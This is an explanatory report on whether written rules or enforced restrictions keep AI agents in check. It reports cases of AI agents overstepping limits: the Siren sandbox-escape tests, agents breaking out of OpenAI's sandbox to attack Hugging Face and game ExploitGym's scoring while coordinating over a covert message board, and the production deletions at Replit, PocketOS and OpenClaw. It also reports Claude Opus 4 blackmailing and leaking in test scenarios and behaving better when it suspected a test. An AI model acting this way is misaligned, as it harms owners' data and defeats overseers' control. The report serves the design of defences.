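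Anthropic also designed the scenarios to produce bad behaviour. It revised the prompts until two Claude models, including Opus 4, misbehaved more often, and it removed honest options, for instance by making the other executives unreachable. When it removed both the conflict and the threat, no model attempted blackmail, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments at the time. The 75% is best read as how often a clear rule failed under extreme pressure.

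### Sandboxes with a deliberate way out

Opus 4 is now an old model. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a more recent test of how agents respond to temptation. O'Rahilly and Kaviani built Siren at Anthropic, which now runs it on new Claude models before release. The test gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task.

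*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes 26 weak sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a credential, a file or a service that resembles the internet. Nobody gives the agent permission to leave, and many scenarios add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Anthropic tested six Claude models without its products' usual safeguards. The weak sandboxes ran inside a hardened one, so an agent that escaped was still contained.

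As 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, explains on the Chinese news site DoNews, Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of behaviour:

1. Reaching outside: the agent accesses something beyond the sandbox, or tries to.
2. Using what is there: the agent takes the file or credential and works with it.
3. Misaligned use: the agent does so although no reasonable reading of the task allows it.

An agent that looks around outside but leaves everything alone counts as reaching outside, not as misaligned use. The four newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5) reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6%. That rate was much higher for the older Mythos 5 (25.8%) and Mythos 5.1 (12.7%).

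Faisal also reports a separate test, with over 1,800 scenarios, of how often agents use outside material in general. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, three of the newest models. The two tests use different scenarios, so subtracting one test's rates from the other's would be meaningless. News coverage has sometimes confused the measures. The headline *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) presents the highest rate of reaching outside as a rate of escapes, though the figure includes unsuccessful attempts.

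Anthropic then changed the prompt to name the type of sandbox and list six rules about the boundary, including one to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". Agents reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often, depending on the model. In the four newest models, the rate fell from at least 21% to about 2% or less, a reduction of roughly 90% or more, so the smaller reductions must belong to Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1.

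Removing the deadlines and cost warnings from the prompt changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. When Anthropic deleted passages that gave the agent wide powers on its machine or asked for a thorough search and an account of everything checked, the rate changed by 23–26 points in five of the six models. A deployer might add such passages to make an agent more diligent.

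Two further measures went beyond the wording of the prompt. Giving the agent a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox reduced how often it reached outside the sandbox by 7–33 points. Cross reports that the other measure, Claude Code's model-based reviewer, auto mode, blocked 96–100% of the misaligned uses when Anthropic replayed recorded runs. This is far better than its results on ambiguous requests, but O'Rahilly and Kaviani had also used Siren to tune auto mode.

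With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, the models reached outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five of the models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Because auto mode can block an action regardless of what the agent's model does, these figures don't show how well prohibitions work alone. But in the newest models, the written rules had already removed most of the problem.

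According to Faisal, Anthropic's lesson is that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren could not have shown this, because every barrier in it was deliberately built with a way through. 杨 reports Anthropic's own warning that the added measures don't replace a correctly configured and patched sandbox, and that the rates don't predict how often agents escape in real use.

### Do the models suspect a test?

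An agent that finds a stray password and a partly open sandbox may well suspect that it is being tested. Anthropic cautions that newer models may behave better in Siren partly because of such suspicions, as the blogger claudenews notes in *When an agent can escape* (2026). Mythos 5.2 voiced them more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

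Older evidence suggests that whether a model believes it is being tested could matter a lot. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, the model attempted blackmail in 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test and 55.1% of those where it said it was real. This roughly eightfold gap is large enough to take seriously, although a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

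For Siren, this means that some of the improvement between Mythos 5 and the newest models could come from better recognition of tests. According to 杨, Anthropic thinks that training on boundaries probably contributed, but doesn't fully know why the models improved. Test recognition is somewhat less of a problem for measuring the effect of the six written rules, because Anthropic compared each model with itself. But a prompt that spells out the boundary of a visibly broken sandbox could make a model more likely to suspect a test.

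### What moves the rates

Three of the four studies compared the same models with and without a written rule. The last column of the table gives the relative reduction.

| Test | Text added to the prompt | Rate without it | Rate with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Gong, all five models | General policies | 95.3% | 40.7% | 57% |
| Wu and Gong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General policies | 90.0% | 25.0% | 72% |
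| Wu and Gong, GPT-5.4 nano | General policies | 98.3% | 85.0% | 14% |
| Anthropic, blackmail by Claude Opus 4 | Three prohibitions | 96% | 37% | 61% |
| Anthropic, leaking by Claude Opus 4 | Three prohibitions | 96% | 75% | 22% |
| O’Rahilly and Kaviani, reaching outside, four newest models | Sandbox type and six rules | 21–32% | About 2% or less | About 90% or more |

Every rule in the table reduced the behaviour it prohibited, most by more than half. A few lines of text take little effort to add, so a company has little reason to leave them out. But the reductions range from 14% to over 90%, so no single figure can describe how effective prohibitions are.

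Some of the variation comes from the model. Wu and Gong's policies reduced violations about five times as much in Claude Sonnet 4.6 as in GPT-5.4 nano, with the same text and the same cases. Some models also followed Uppala's written rule about permitted tools far more reliably than others. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore make its rules less effective, even if their wording stays the same.

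The incentive to break a rule also affects how well the rule works. The same three prohibitions reduced blackmail by Opus 4 by 61% but leaking by only 22%, although the assigned goal and the threat of replacement were the same in both tests. Leaking may have been harder to suppress because it served the assigned goal directly, by passing the blueprints to a company that claimed to share that goal. When there was no goal conflict or threat, Opus 4 neither blackmailed nor leaked, even without the prohibitions, so a rule can look more effective than it is if it hasn't been tested against a competing goal.

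Wording elsewhere in the prompt also affects what a model does. Anthropic tested Opus 4 with each of eight goals in a version of the leaking scenario that had no threat of replacement. The model leaked in 2% of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first, and in 84% when it was to promote individual autonomy. Siren's sentences about authority and thoroughness had a similar effect, though none mentioned leaving the sandbox.

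The support agent's company can't apply any of these percentages to its own rule. It would have to run its own trials, including cases where deleting a record is the easiest way to satisfy a customer, and repeat them even after changes that seem unrelated to deletion. If someone adds "Do whatever it takes to resolve the request" to the system prompt, the agent may start deleting more records, even though the rule against it is still there.

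## What do permissions, sandboxes and removed tools guarantee, and when do they fail?

Version B of the support agent has a read-only database account, so it cannot delete anything from the database, even if its prompt includes a line like "Do whatever it takes to resolve the request." A restriction like this guarantees that the blocked action fails regardless of what the model outputs, provided that every attempt goes through the check and the check is correctly configured and has no exploitable flaw.

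Security engineers worked out these conditions long before language models existed. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, restate them for people who build agents. They describe a reference monitor, a trusted component that checks requests from untrusted software against a policy and approves or rejects them. It must check every request (complete mediation). The policy should grant only the rights the task needs (least privilege) and reject anything it doesn't list. The untrusted software must also be unable to alter the monitor or the policy. An assessment covers only the components examined, so a new version of the monitor or a new type of request calls for a new assessment.

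When all the conditions hold, *q* is zero and nobody needs to know *p*. If one fails, the outcome depends on the model again, but now partly on its skill at finding the gap and getting through it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested models in containers (a common type of sandbox) that had known weaknesses. Large frontier models escaped from containers with common misconfigurations at high rates, in tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour. The tests date from March 2026, and newer models are probably better at this.

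### Credentials, files and networks

The support agent's company can start by giving the agent a narrow credential, such as a database account that can read customer records and change only the address field. Telling the agent to prefer its weaker tools is a poor substitute. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough, especially after a temporary failure.

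The agent could still leak a narrow credential. To prevent that, the company can keep the database password outside the sandbox, in a small program that logs in on the agent's behalf and returns only the requested record. The agent then can't leak the password, though it can still request any record the program is set to fetch. Anthropic uses a related design in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store. The virtual machine, a simulated computer in which the agent's code runs, gets a token with fewer rights that lasts for one session.

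Anthropic isolates files and processes differently in each of its agent products. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read the developer's files but write only inside the project folder, and it denies network access by default. Cowork's virtual machine has its own operating system and contains only the folders the user shares. The user can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. An agent that can write to a file can presumably still empty it, so the last mode may not protect the support agent's company from losing data.

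The products also differ in how exceptions arise. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it, so a planted instruction or a careless approval can let a command run unsandboxed. The first version of Cowork had no such process because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the harness outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved locally installed connectors outside, where the virtual machine's limits don't cover them.

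A check can also come too late. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at start-up, before asking the user whether to trust the project. Outsiders reported three vulnerabilities that let code run before the user had agreed. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer.

With egress control, the sandbox's traffic typically goes through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list and drops requests to addresses not on it. In Anthropic's exercise with the malicious prompt, a control like this would have stopped the employee's cloud credentials from leaving, whoever gave the instruction. But the list has to include every address the product needs. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service, and an outside party showed that hidden instructions in a shared file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. "The sandbox worked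 perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. A new proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

Anthropic concludes that approving an address means approving every function available there. It also advises being especially suspicious of custom-built parts, because its own proxy failed while the widely used isolation software did not.

The company could remove the delete tool, but removal can also interfere with legitimate work. *SkillScope* (2026) examined skills, packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Deleting the parts with excessive privileges made agents much worse at legitimate tasks. When those parts stayed available only to tasks that needed them, all 249 test tasks still worked. However, excessive privileges remained in 27 of 249 task chains, partly because agents overlooked the added constraints in a long context. Some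 of those constraints were evidently prohibitions, written as text that the agent had to follow.

### ActPlane: a check inside the operating system

The mechanisms so far control access to data, addresses and tools. Many rules instead concern what an agent does and in what order, such as "run the tests before saving a change to the project". ActPlane, the policy engine that Zheng and colleagues built to catch actions inside scripts, also covers some of these rules. It works as follows:

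1. A language model translates the written rules into a small formal language. One rule from a real project blocks the deletion of anything in a certain data folder.
2. Before the agent starts, a privileged program loads the engine and these rules into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent can add stricter rules of its own later, but it cannot loosen the ones already there.
3. The engine checks the agent's operations, and those of every program it starts, whenever one of them runs a program, opens, writes or deletes a file, or connects to a network.
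4. The engine labels whatever has touched sensitive data. A process that reads a password file gets a label, which passes to the files it writes and the processes it starts. A rule can then forbid network connections from anything with that label.
5. When an operation breaks a rule, the engine blocks it, kills the process responsible or notifies the agent, depending on the rule. It also supplies an explanation.

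Only a block prevents an operation. A kill comes after the operation, and a notice stops nothing, so a notice is in effect a prohibition delivered late. When a model translated 607 rules from real projects, 66% of the resulting clauses were notices, 29% were blocks and 5% were kills.

To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues took 38 of these rules and had a model generate five sessions for each. Two sessions complied with the rule, and three broke it directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. Another agent then continued each session for up to five steps. An outcome counted as correct if the agent complied again after a violation, or if a compliant session continued without wrongful interference.

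| System | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant sessions disrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns applied to tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| Data-flow tracking at the tool-call level | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane's lead over the tool-call systems came mainly from the scripts and the harmless-looking files. Without the explanations, the engine detected about as many violations (75.4%, compared with 77.2% with them), but agents went on to comply after only 31.4% of detections, compared with 97.7%.

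An engine in the kernel still missed almost a quarter of the violations. Zheng and colleagues attribute this largely to the translation, which made some rules too narrow. Other rules were too broad and caused 17 of the 18 disruptions. The engine applied its rules, but they didn't match the projects' intended restrictions, so the condition that failed was correct configuration. After the model revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. But the model had seen the evidence from the missed sessions, so that figure probably overstates how well the revised rules would detect new violations.

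ActPlane was also tested on 361 workplace tasks that could not be completed without doing something unsafe. Without enforcement, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%, using rules that a model had written from the task descriptions alone. The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a separate service that ActPlane did not monitor. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had done nothing unsafe without enforcement.

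The checks take little computing time. With 32 rules, they slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9%. With 100 rules, they slowed a demanding software build by at most 8.4%.

### Rules about meaning, purpose and earlier steps

The 607 rules came from a survey by Zheng and colleagues of instruction files in 64 popular software projects. Of the 1,361 rules they found, only 45% concern operations that ActPlane can check. Another 38% concern the contents of files, such as which programming style to use, and other software can check some of those. The remaining 17% concern reasoning or communication, such as "Always explain your reasoning before changes," which no permission or sandbox can enforce.

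Even a rule about observable operations often omits information needed to enforce it. Among the rules that software could check in principle, 26.4% name the exact commands and files. Most of the others require knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the full test suite. About 9% depend on the current task. For example, enforcing "Do not update dependencies without approval" requires information about what the user has approved.

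Purpose is a bigger problem for general assistants, because whether they should use a tool depends on the request. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool that sends money. The agent should use it when the user asks for a refund to the person who paid last week, but using it when the user asks for a summary of the inbox would be theft. A fixed permission allows the tool in both cases or in neither. The agent's operator could permit different tools for each request, but permitting this one for the refund would still let the agent send any amount to any account. The operator can't set the recipient and amount in advance, because they are unknown until the agent has read the transactions.

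In Sapien, a policy engine from Google, a model writes a new policy for each request. The model sees only the request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in an email can't influence the policy. Other software then checks every tool call against the policy, and a second model answers narrow yes-or-no questions that code can't decide. For the refund, the policy allows a payment only after the agent has read the transactions, and only if they list the recipient as a sender and include the amount.

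Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and worked out whether the policy would allow the attack, rather than counting how often the agent misbehaved. This amounts to setting *p* to 1 and examining *q*. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks in one benchmark. In another, with longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. Agents' success at ordinary tasks stayed within a few percent of their success without restrictions.

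On the longer tasks, a hijacked agent could still carry out between 15% and 38% of the attacks without breaking the policy. A vague request produces a broad policy, and Sapien isn't meant to catch the mistake when a user asks for the wrong file to be deleted. If the engine works and the agent cannot bypass it, a payment outside the policy fails however the agent behaves. But whether the policy fits the user's purpose depends on the model that wrote it.

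Christodorescu and colleagues regard such task-specific policies as an open research problem. A user may ask an agent to comment on a discussion page and then to summarise it. The second task requires different rights, and by the time the agent starts it, it has already read untrusted text. They also note that rules are hard to write at the level where some agents act. An agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a list of permitted clicks can't express "don't buy anything". One research system instead checks the web requests that result from the clicks.

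Several of the 11 attacks relied on actions the agent was allowed to take. One coding agent had a tool for making test servers reachable from the internet, and an attacker's text led the agent to expose all its files. Another agent could edit its own configuration, including the list of commands that ran without approval. Version B of the support agent has a similar weakness. It can't delete a customer's record, but it can read the record and email it to someone else.

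### What restrictions cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how access restrictions affected 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights, could write to only a small part of the file system, and could contact only a fixed list of addresses. Success rates fell for all 12 agents, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost.

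Seven of the tasks became impossible because they required something that the policy forbade. They could account for up to 7.9 percentage points of any agent's drop in success rate, which is more than Grok 4.5's total drop. Most of GPT-5.6 Luna's drop came from losing administrator rights, which reduced its success rate from 71.9% to 56.6%. Adding the file and network limits reduced it only slightly further, to 53.9%. With three trials per task, small differences between agents mean little.

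Nobody told these agents about the limits, so they learned of them only from ordinary error messages. A company that explains its restrictions might lose less, given how much ActPlane's explanations helped, but Davidovich and colleagues didn't test this. They also cite CaMeL, an earlier system that enforces a fixed security policy on an agent. CaMeL lowered the success rate by several points and had a 2.8-fold token overhead.

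Restrictions can also save work. Claude Code's sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% because the agent can run inside it largely without interruption. Cowork's virtual machine confines the agent, but it also prevents companies' security software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

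### How agents got from OpenAI's sandbox to Hugging Face

Testers sometimes leave an environment open by mistake, but agents can also escape a sandbox that its developer has tested and validated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this happened in July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards of its public products for the test to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

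OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the agents had no direct internet access. They could install software packages through Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to download the packages.

The problems began during training runs in May. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that needed a missing file and left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. They could do this with the shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without needing a security flaw. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that the service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. By May 26,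 agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response in July didn't grasp their significance. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring alert followed, but the on-call staff advised that the test run could continue. On July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flaw it had found and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

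A day later, agents had a new message board and internet access again. On July 9, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through another previously unknown flaw in the package service.

Once online, agents used login details that people had accidentally made public and flaws in the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of its production infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board, though they should have been isolated from one another, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym scored their work so they could cheat on tasks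 that were often impossible.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Prohibitions also failed to prevent the attack. The test's instructions told agents to use only one specified flaw in each target program, and some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI later found that its production harness and system prompt can reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but the test used neither.

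OpenAI's statement that the agents had no direct internet access was accurate, and the network controls did refuse the direct connection. But the agents could still reach the internet. Ruling that out would also have required every permitted service to be free of exploitable flaws. OpenAI could not have listed flaws that nobody knew about, but it could have asked whether the agents needed a live service with its own internet connection, or whether a fixed set of packages, downloaded in advance, would have been enough.

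The incident also shows a limit to Anthropic's advice about custom-built parts. The package service was an established commercial product, and agents still found several new flaws in it. A long record of withstanding human attackers may be weaker evidence of security when many capable agents can search for flaws for days and share what they find.

### What OpenAI changed in its infrastructure

On July 20, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. It required all workloads in the affected research environment to run in virtual-machine sandboxes and initially blocked all outbound network access from them. It also cut the environment off from the package service, which it later removed, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster.

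The longer-term changes are meant to prevent a single failure from opening a way out:

- High-risk code has to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and an independent set at the cluster around it.
- Technical controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits.
- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system, apart from a cached web service that some of them need.
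- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other internal services that such workloads can still contact.
- OpenAI is developing automated tests in which its own models look for ways through the isolation, because routine changes by staff can open new gaps.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

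Two layers are much stronger than one only if they fail independently. Suppose each lets through 1% of serious attempts. If failures are unrelated, about 0.01% get through both. But if one stolen administrator login opens both layers, the second adds no protection against an agent that has it. This is a realistic concern because on July 19 agents moved from a single container to control of a whole cluster, partly with credentials they found.

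In July, OpenAI said that its strict controls came "at the cost of research velocity". It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI, its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

The cached web service remains a permitted route towards the internet. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to go online and create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's login details. The new limits on high-risk workloads therefore depend on how well OpenAI has secured the service, and OpenAI's automated tests need to cover it as well as the sandbox.

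## Where have AI products relied on a written rule that looked like a safeguard?

In the Hugging Face incident, agents broke through restrictions that OpenAI had built. In three widely reported accidents, commercial agents deleted data without having to break through restrictions, because each agent had, or found, working access to the data and nothing effective stood in the way except written instructions.

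Accidents like these don't establish a failure rate, because nobody counts the times an agent followed a similar instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, for example, links five press reports about the accident at Replit but doesn't record how many runs went well. Still, a single accident refutes a claim that an agent cannot do something.

### Replit's "code freeze"

Replit runs a platform where users describe software in ordinary language and an agent writes it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing the agent and posting about it publicly. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze".

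Fortune described the freeze as protection against changes to production systems, the ones in live use. A software company can enforce such a freeze, for instance by having its code repository reject all changes until a set date. Lemkin's freeze seems to have consisted of instructions to the agent. The AI Incident Database refers to repeated instructions not to make changes, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, mentions no failed freeze setting in the reply Fortune quotes.

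Masad wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The agent could do this because it had access to production, much as version A of the support agent has an account that can delete.

Lemkin's complaint that the tool "ignores all orders" was about its propensity, but Replit's main fix changed its access. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically and improved its rollback system. The separation protects production data however the model interprets the word "freeze", provided that the development side holds no production credentials. It doesn't enforce the freeze, since the agent can still rewrite code. For that, Masad promised a "planning/chat-only mode". That name could describe a mode that removes the agent's tools for making changes or one that merely tells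 the model to plan.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it apologised and wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked. A model generates such text in response to an accusing question, using whatever the conversation contains, so the apology is not a record of what caused the earlier command, though some headlines quoted it as a confession. The agent was also wrong when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he then recovered the data himself.

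### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor deleted the company's production database. It was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

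Crane writes that two sets of rules were in force, one in Cursor's system prompt and one in PocketOS's project files. The most specific rule in his account forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user has not requested. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording doesn't cover what the agent did, which was to delete a volume at a hosting company. A careful engineer would see that the reason for the rule also applies to that deletion.

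Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He accuses Railway of giving every token full power. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but Crane's covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Both have a point. Crane needed a token that could change domains but not delete volumes, and Railway's ordinary tokens apparently couldn't be limited to particular actions. A token for the staging environment alone would probably still have saved the production data.

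According to Crane, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals test how a model behaves, so they can't show that a deletion is impossible. The only evals Abdelwahab describes are for Railway's own assistant, but the agent here was Cursor's.

Railway did have a real safeguard against deletions, which gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. But programs and agents usually send their requests through Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted volumes at once, so the safeguard lacked the complete mediation required of a reference monitor. A customer had run into the same gap on 13 April after deleting the wrong volume through the API, and did not blame an agent. In the customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee explained that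 the API "bypasses this safeguard".

Railway then changed the infrastructure. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. An agent with a powerful token can still request a deletion, but the owner has two days to notice. Abdelwahab's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is fair for the instant loss of a volume, but it doesn't extend to an agent that erases records inside the database, or to the other things an account-wide token allows. Railway promised only to reconsider how it presents the choice of token.

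The loss was smaller than it first seemed. A day after the deletion, Crane wrote that his newest usable backup was three months old. Leib (2026) reported for ABC in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

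Crane treats the agent's written reply as an admission that it broke every rule it had. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it did, a rule against deleting production data might not have helped either, because the agent would not have known the rule applied. But the only evidence for the guess is text the model generated afterwards. The token's rights and the missing delay are much better established, since Railway confirmed both.

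Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing," and wants enforcement in the tokens and the API instead. One of his proposals is a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first example, typing the volume's name, wouldn't work because an agent can type it. Approval by text message, which he also suggests, would work if the agent can't read the owner's messages.

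### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue of Meta asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her rule, in the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, was "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

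According to Yue, her inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the conversation, and her instruction was lost. This is more plausible than an agent's confession, because condensing is a software step that leaves traces. Yue wasn't certain, though, because she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed one. The only evidence for the whole account is her posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that none of it was real.

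The same request had worked for weeks on what Yue called her "toy inbox". She could learn something from this about how the agent tended to behave in short conversations, but not what it would do once the rule had dropped out of the prompt.

The agent only had to read Yue's mail to make suggestions, so a read-only connection to the mailbox would have been enough. Its access evidently included deletion too, and the screenshot Willison describes shows one command after another while Yue objects. Isolating the agent's computer would have helped less. In Krebs on Security (2026), the technology editor James Wilson criticises people who run OpenClaw without a virtual machine, an isolated network and strict firewall rules. Those precautions are sensible, but an agent subject to all of them can still delete email if it has a working login to the mailbox.

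OpenClaw had not presented written rules as protection. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), in a version from two days before Yue's post, calls guardrails in the system prompt "soft guidance only". It says that "hard enforcement" comes from measures such as tool limits, command approval and sandboxing, and that users can switch these off. Yue's rule was weaker still because she had typed it into the chat. She called the episode a "rookie mistake".

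Yue's attempts to stop the agent show how similar a prompt instruction and an enforced restriction can look to a user. She sent "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". OpenClaw does have an enforced stop in its software, which ends a run when a message consists of certain fixed phrases. PC Gamer relays a reply on X that "stop" alone would have worked. Yue's messages apparently matched none of the phrases, so at most they added text to the model's input. She eventually ran to her computer to kill the processes there.

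The notes for OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 list more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but the phrases make a connection likely. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her messages. This software fix works only for messages on the list. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model as guidance, so "leave my email alone" would still work only if the model followed it.

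The agent apologised, said it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory to get approval before acting, and added "It won't happen again". A rule in a memory file may last longer than one in a chat, but this remedy is still a written prohibition, which does not block the agent from acting without approval.

Yue could have had an enforced version of "ask me first". OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that the machine running a command can check it against a policy and wait for the user's approval, and that it refuses by default if it can't reach anyone. She would still have had to pay some attention, because one of the agent's commands carried a comment about looping until everything old was gone, and carelessly approving a loop like that even once could empty an inbox.

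### "Guardrails", "plan mode" and "sandboxed"

"Guardrail" is the least informative of the terms that vendors use for such limits. OpenClaw applies it to both system prompt text and command approval, though it explains the difference. Railway's reply to the PocketOS accident has "Guardrails fix that" in its title. Railway also has a product feature called Guardrails that lets an administrator turn off certain actions for other members of a team. At the time, the feature covered only creating public web domains and opening public network proxies, not deleting a volume.

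Abdelwahab also presents Railway's enforced limits alongside its "skills", which teach an agent what to check before it deploys software. Unlike the undo period, a skill works only if the agent follows it. Abdelwahab writes that the server through which agents can manage Railway projects offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The fixed set limits what an agent can request through that server, but an agent can still misuse the tools it offers, and the agent at PocketOS called the API directly with a token from a file.

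Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, in which the company promises "Destructive Guardrails" that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that endanger production. The word "can" leaves open whether the feature is on by default, and the quotation doesn't specify whether fixed code or a model stops the action. The company with the support agent would need to know both before relying on such a feature.

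Crane writes that Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to limit an agent to read-only operations until the user approves a plan. He reports that in December 2025, after an agent deleted files and shut down processes, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". If that wording is accurate, at least part of Plan Mode is a restriction, and it had a defect. But the user had also typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged this and then ran more commands. Fixing Plan Mode would not make the model more likely to follow a typed instruction.

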